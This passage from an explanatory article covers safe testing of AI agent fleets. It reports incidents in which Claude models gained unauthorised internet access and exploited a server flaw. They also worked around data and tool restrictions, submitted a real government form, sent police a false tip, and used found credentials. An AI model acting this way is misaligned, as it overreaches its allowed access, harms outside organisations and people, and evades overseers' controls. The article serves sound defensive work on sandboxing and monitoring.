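Such evidence will be hard to collect, because companies that look harder find more incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found records that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Better searching alone had raised the count by a third. A fairer study would introduce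 the guidance in randomly chosen fleets first, then compare fleets on a result that doesn't depend on monitoring, such as the number of customers given a wrong refund.

### When the test itself does harm

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it spotted the problem. It later acknowledged it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

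In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases from other evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

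Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The article also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Claude sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later.

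A delay like that would be much more serious with a large fleet. Suppose an agent wrongly submits a form once in 10,000 tasks. If 10,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, they will submit about ten such forms a day, or 720 in 72 days.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but those tests don't show how well the safeguards would handle new kinds of cases.

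### How to run a safer test

Anthropic's rules for outside testers, written for cybersecurity evaluations, are also useful for testing fleets. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and connect only to the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, with people watching closely and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

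For the refund shop, the most important precaution is to keep the real bank's passwords out of the sandbox. The customers should be fictitious, with email addresses that the shop controls, so that an agent can't email a real person by mistake. If the fake bank crashes, the run should end. The government form shows what can happen when an agent loses its practice copy and can still reach the real one.

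Instructions are a weaker safeguard, but they take almost no effort to add. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the second statement is false, the model may treat real systems as part of the simulation. The false police tip suggests that a list of permitted actions is also safer than a list of forbidden ones.

The shop should set spending limits outside the agents' control. If a run normally costs $20, software could stop it at $60, in case agents get stuck messaging each other. In a live test, the bank could refuse further refunds once they reach a fixed daily total.

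Everyone involved should also agree in advance when to stop. The shop might end a live test if any claim waits more than 30 minutes, if a refund reaches the wrong customer, or if the monitoring fails. The person running the test should be able to stop it without asking permission. Without this agreement, people may be tempted to let an interesting test continue, and an early warning can look harmless, as one did to OpenAI's staff before the attack on Hugging Face.

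Anthropic now uses software that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during its evaluations. When the software detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. The shop needs someone on duty to receive such alerts, and staff to delete any planted messages from the agents' files and memory after the test.

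### What isolation hides

A sealed sandbox would have prevented the false police tip, but it would also leave out some of the conditions that lead agents to misbehave. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for data that a local government charged for. It found working access tokens in a settings file that the government's online map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Few designers would think to put such a flaw in a fake map, so a company that tests only on simplified copies of websites might never learn that its agents will use credentials they find.

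But the organisations behind those websites never agreed to take part in a test, and more realistic results don't justify risking harm to them. A company can recover some of the realism by copying real pages, flaws included, into the sandbox. Where agents need live information, software could let them read a short list of approved sites and block them from submitting anything.

Isolation also makes comparison harder, because public benchmarks for web search use the live internet by default. In its October report, Anthropic announced no changes to web access in its customer products, so Claude can still encounter conditions in everyday use that its internal evaluations no longer include.

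Anthropic tells testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way around the rules. Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. But real fleets receive such tasks too, so the shop should still include claims with missing records in the sealed sandbox, where a workaround can't hurt anyone. During live tests, it should send such claims to a person.

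Teams can also isolate some stressors more than others. AWS notes that a shared staging environment, where developers try out new versions, catches new faults sooner, while a separate one limits the damage from exploratory tests. The shop could test slow tools in staging and hostile messages in a separate sandbox. It would then need live tests only for what it can't measure in either, such as how quickly the real bank responds during a surge.
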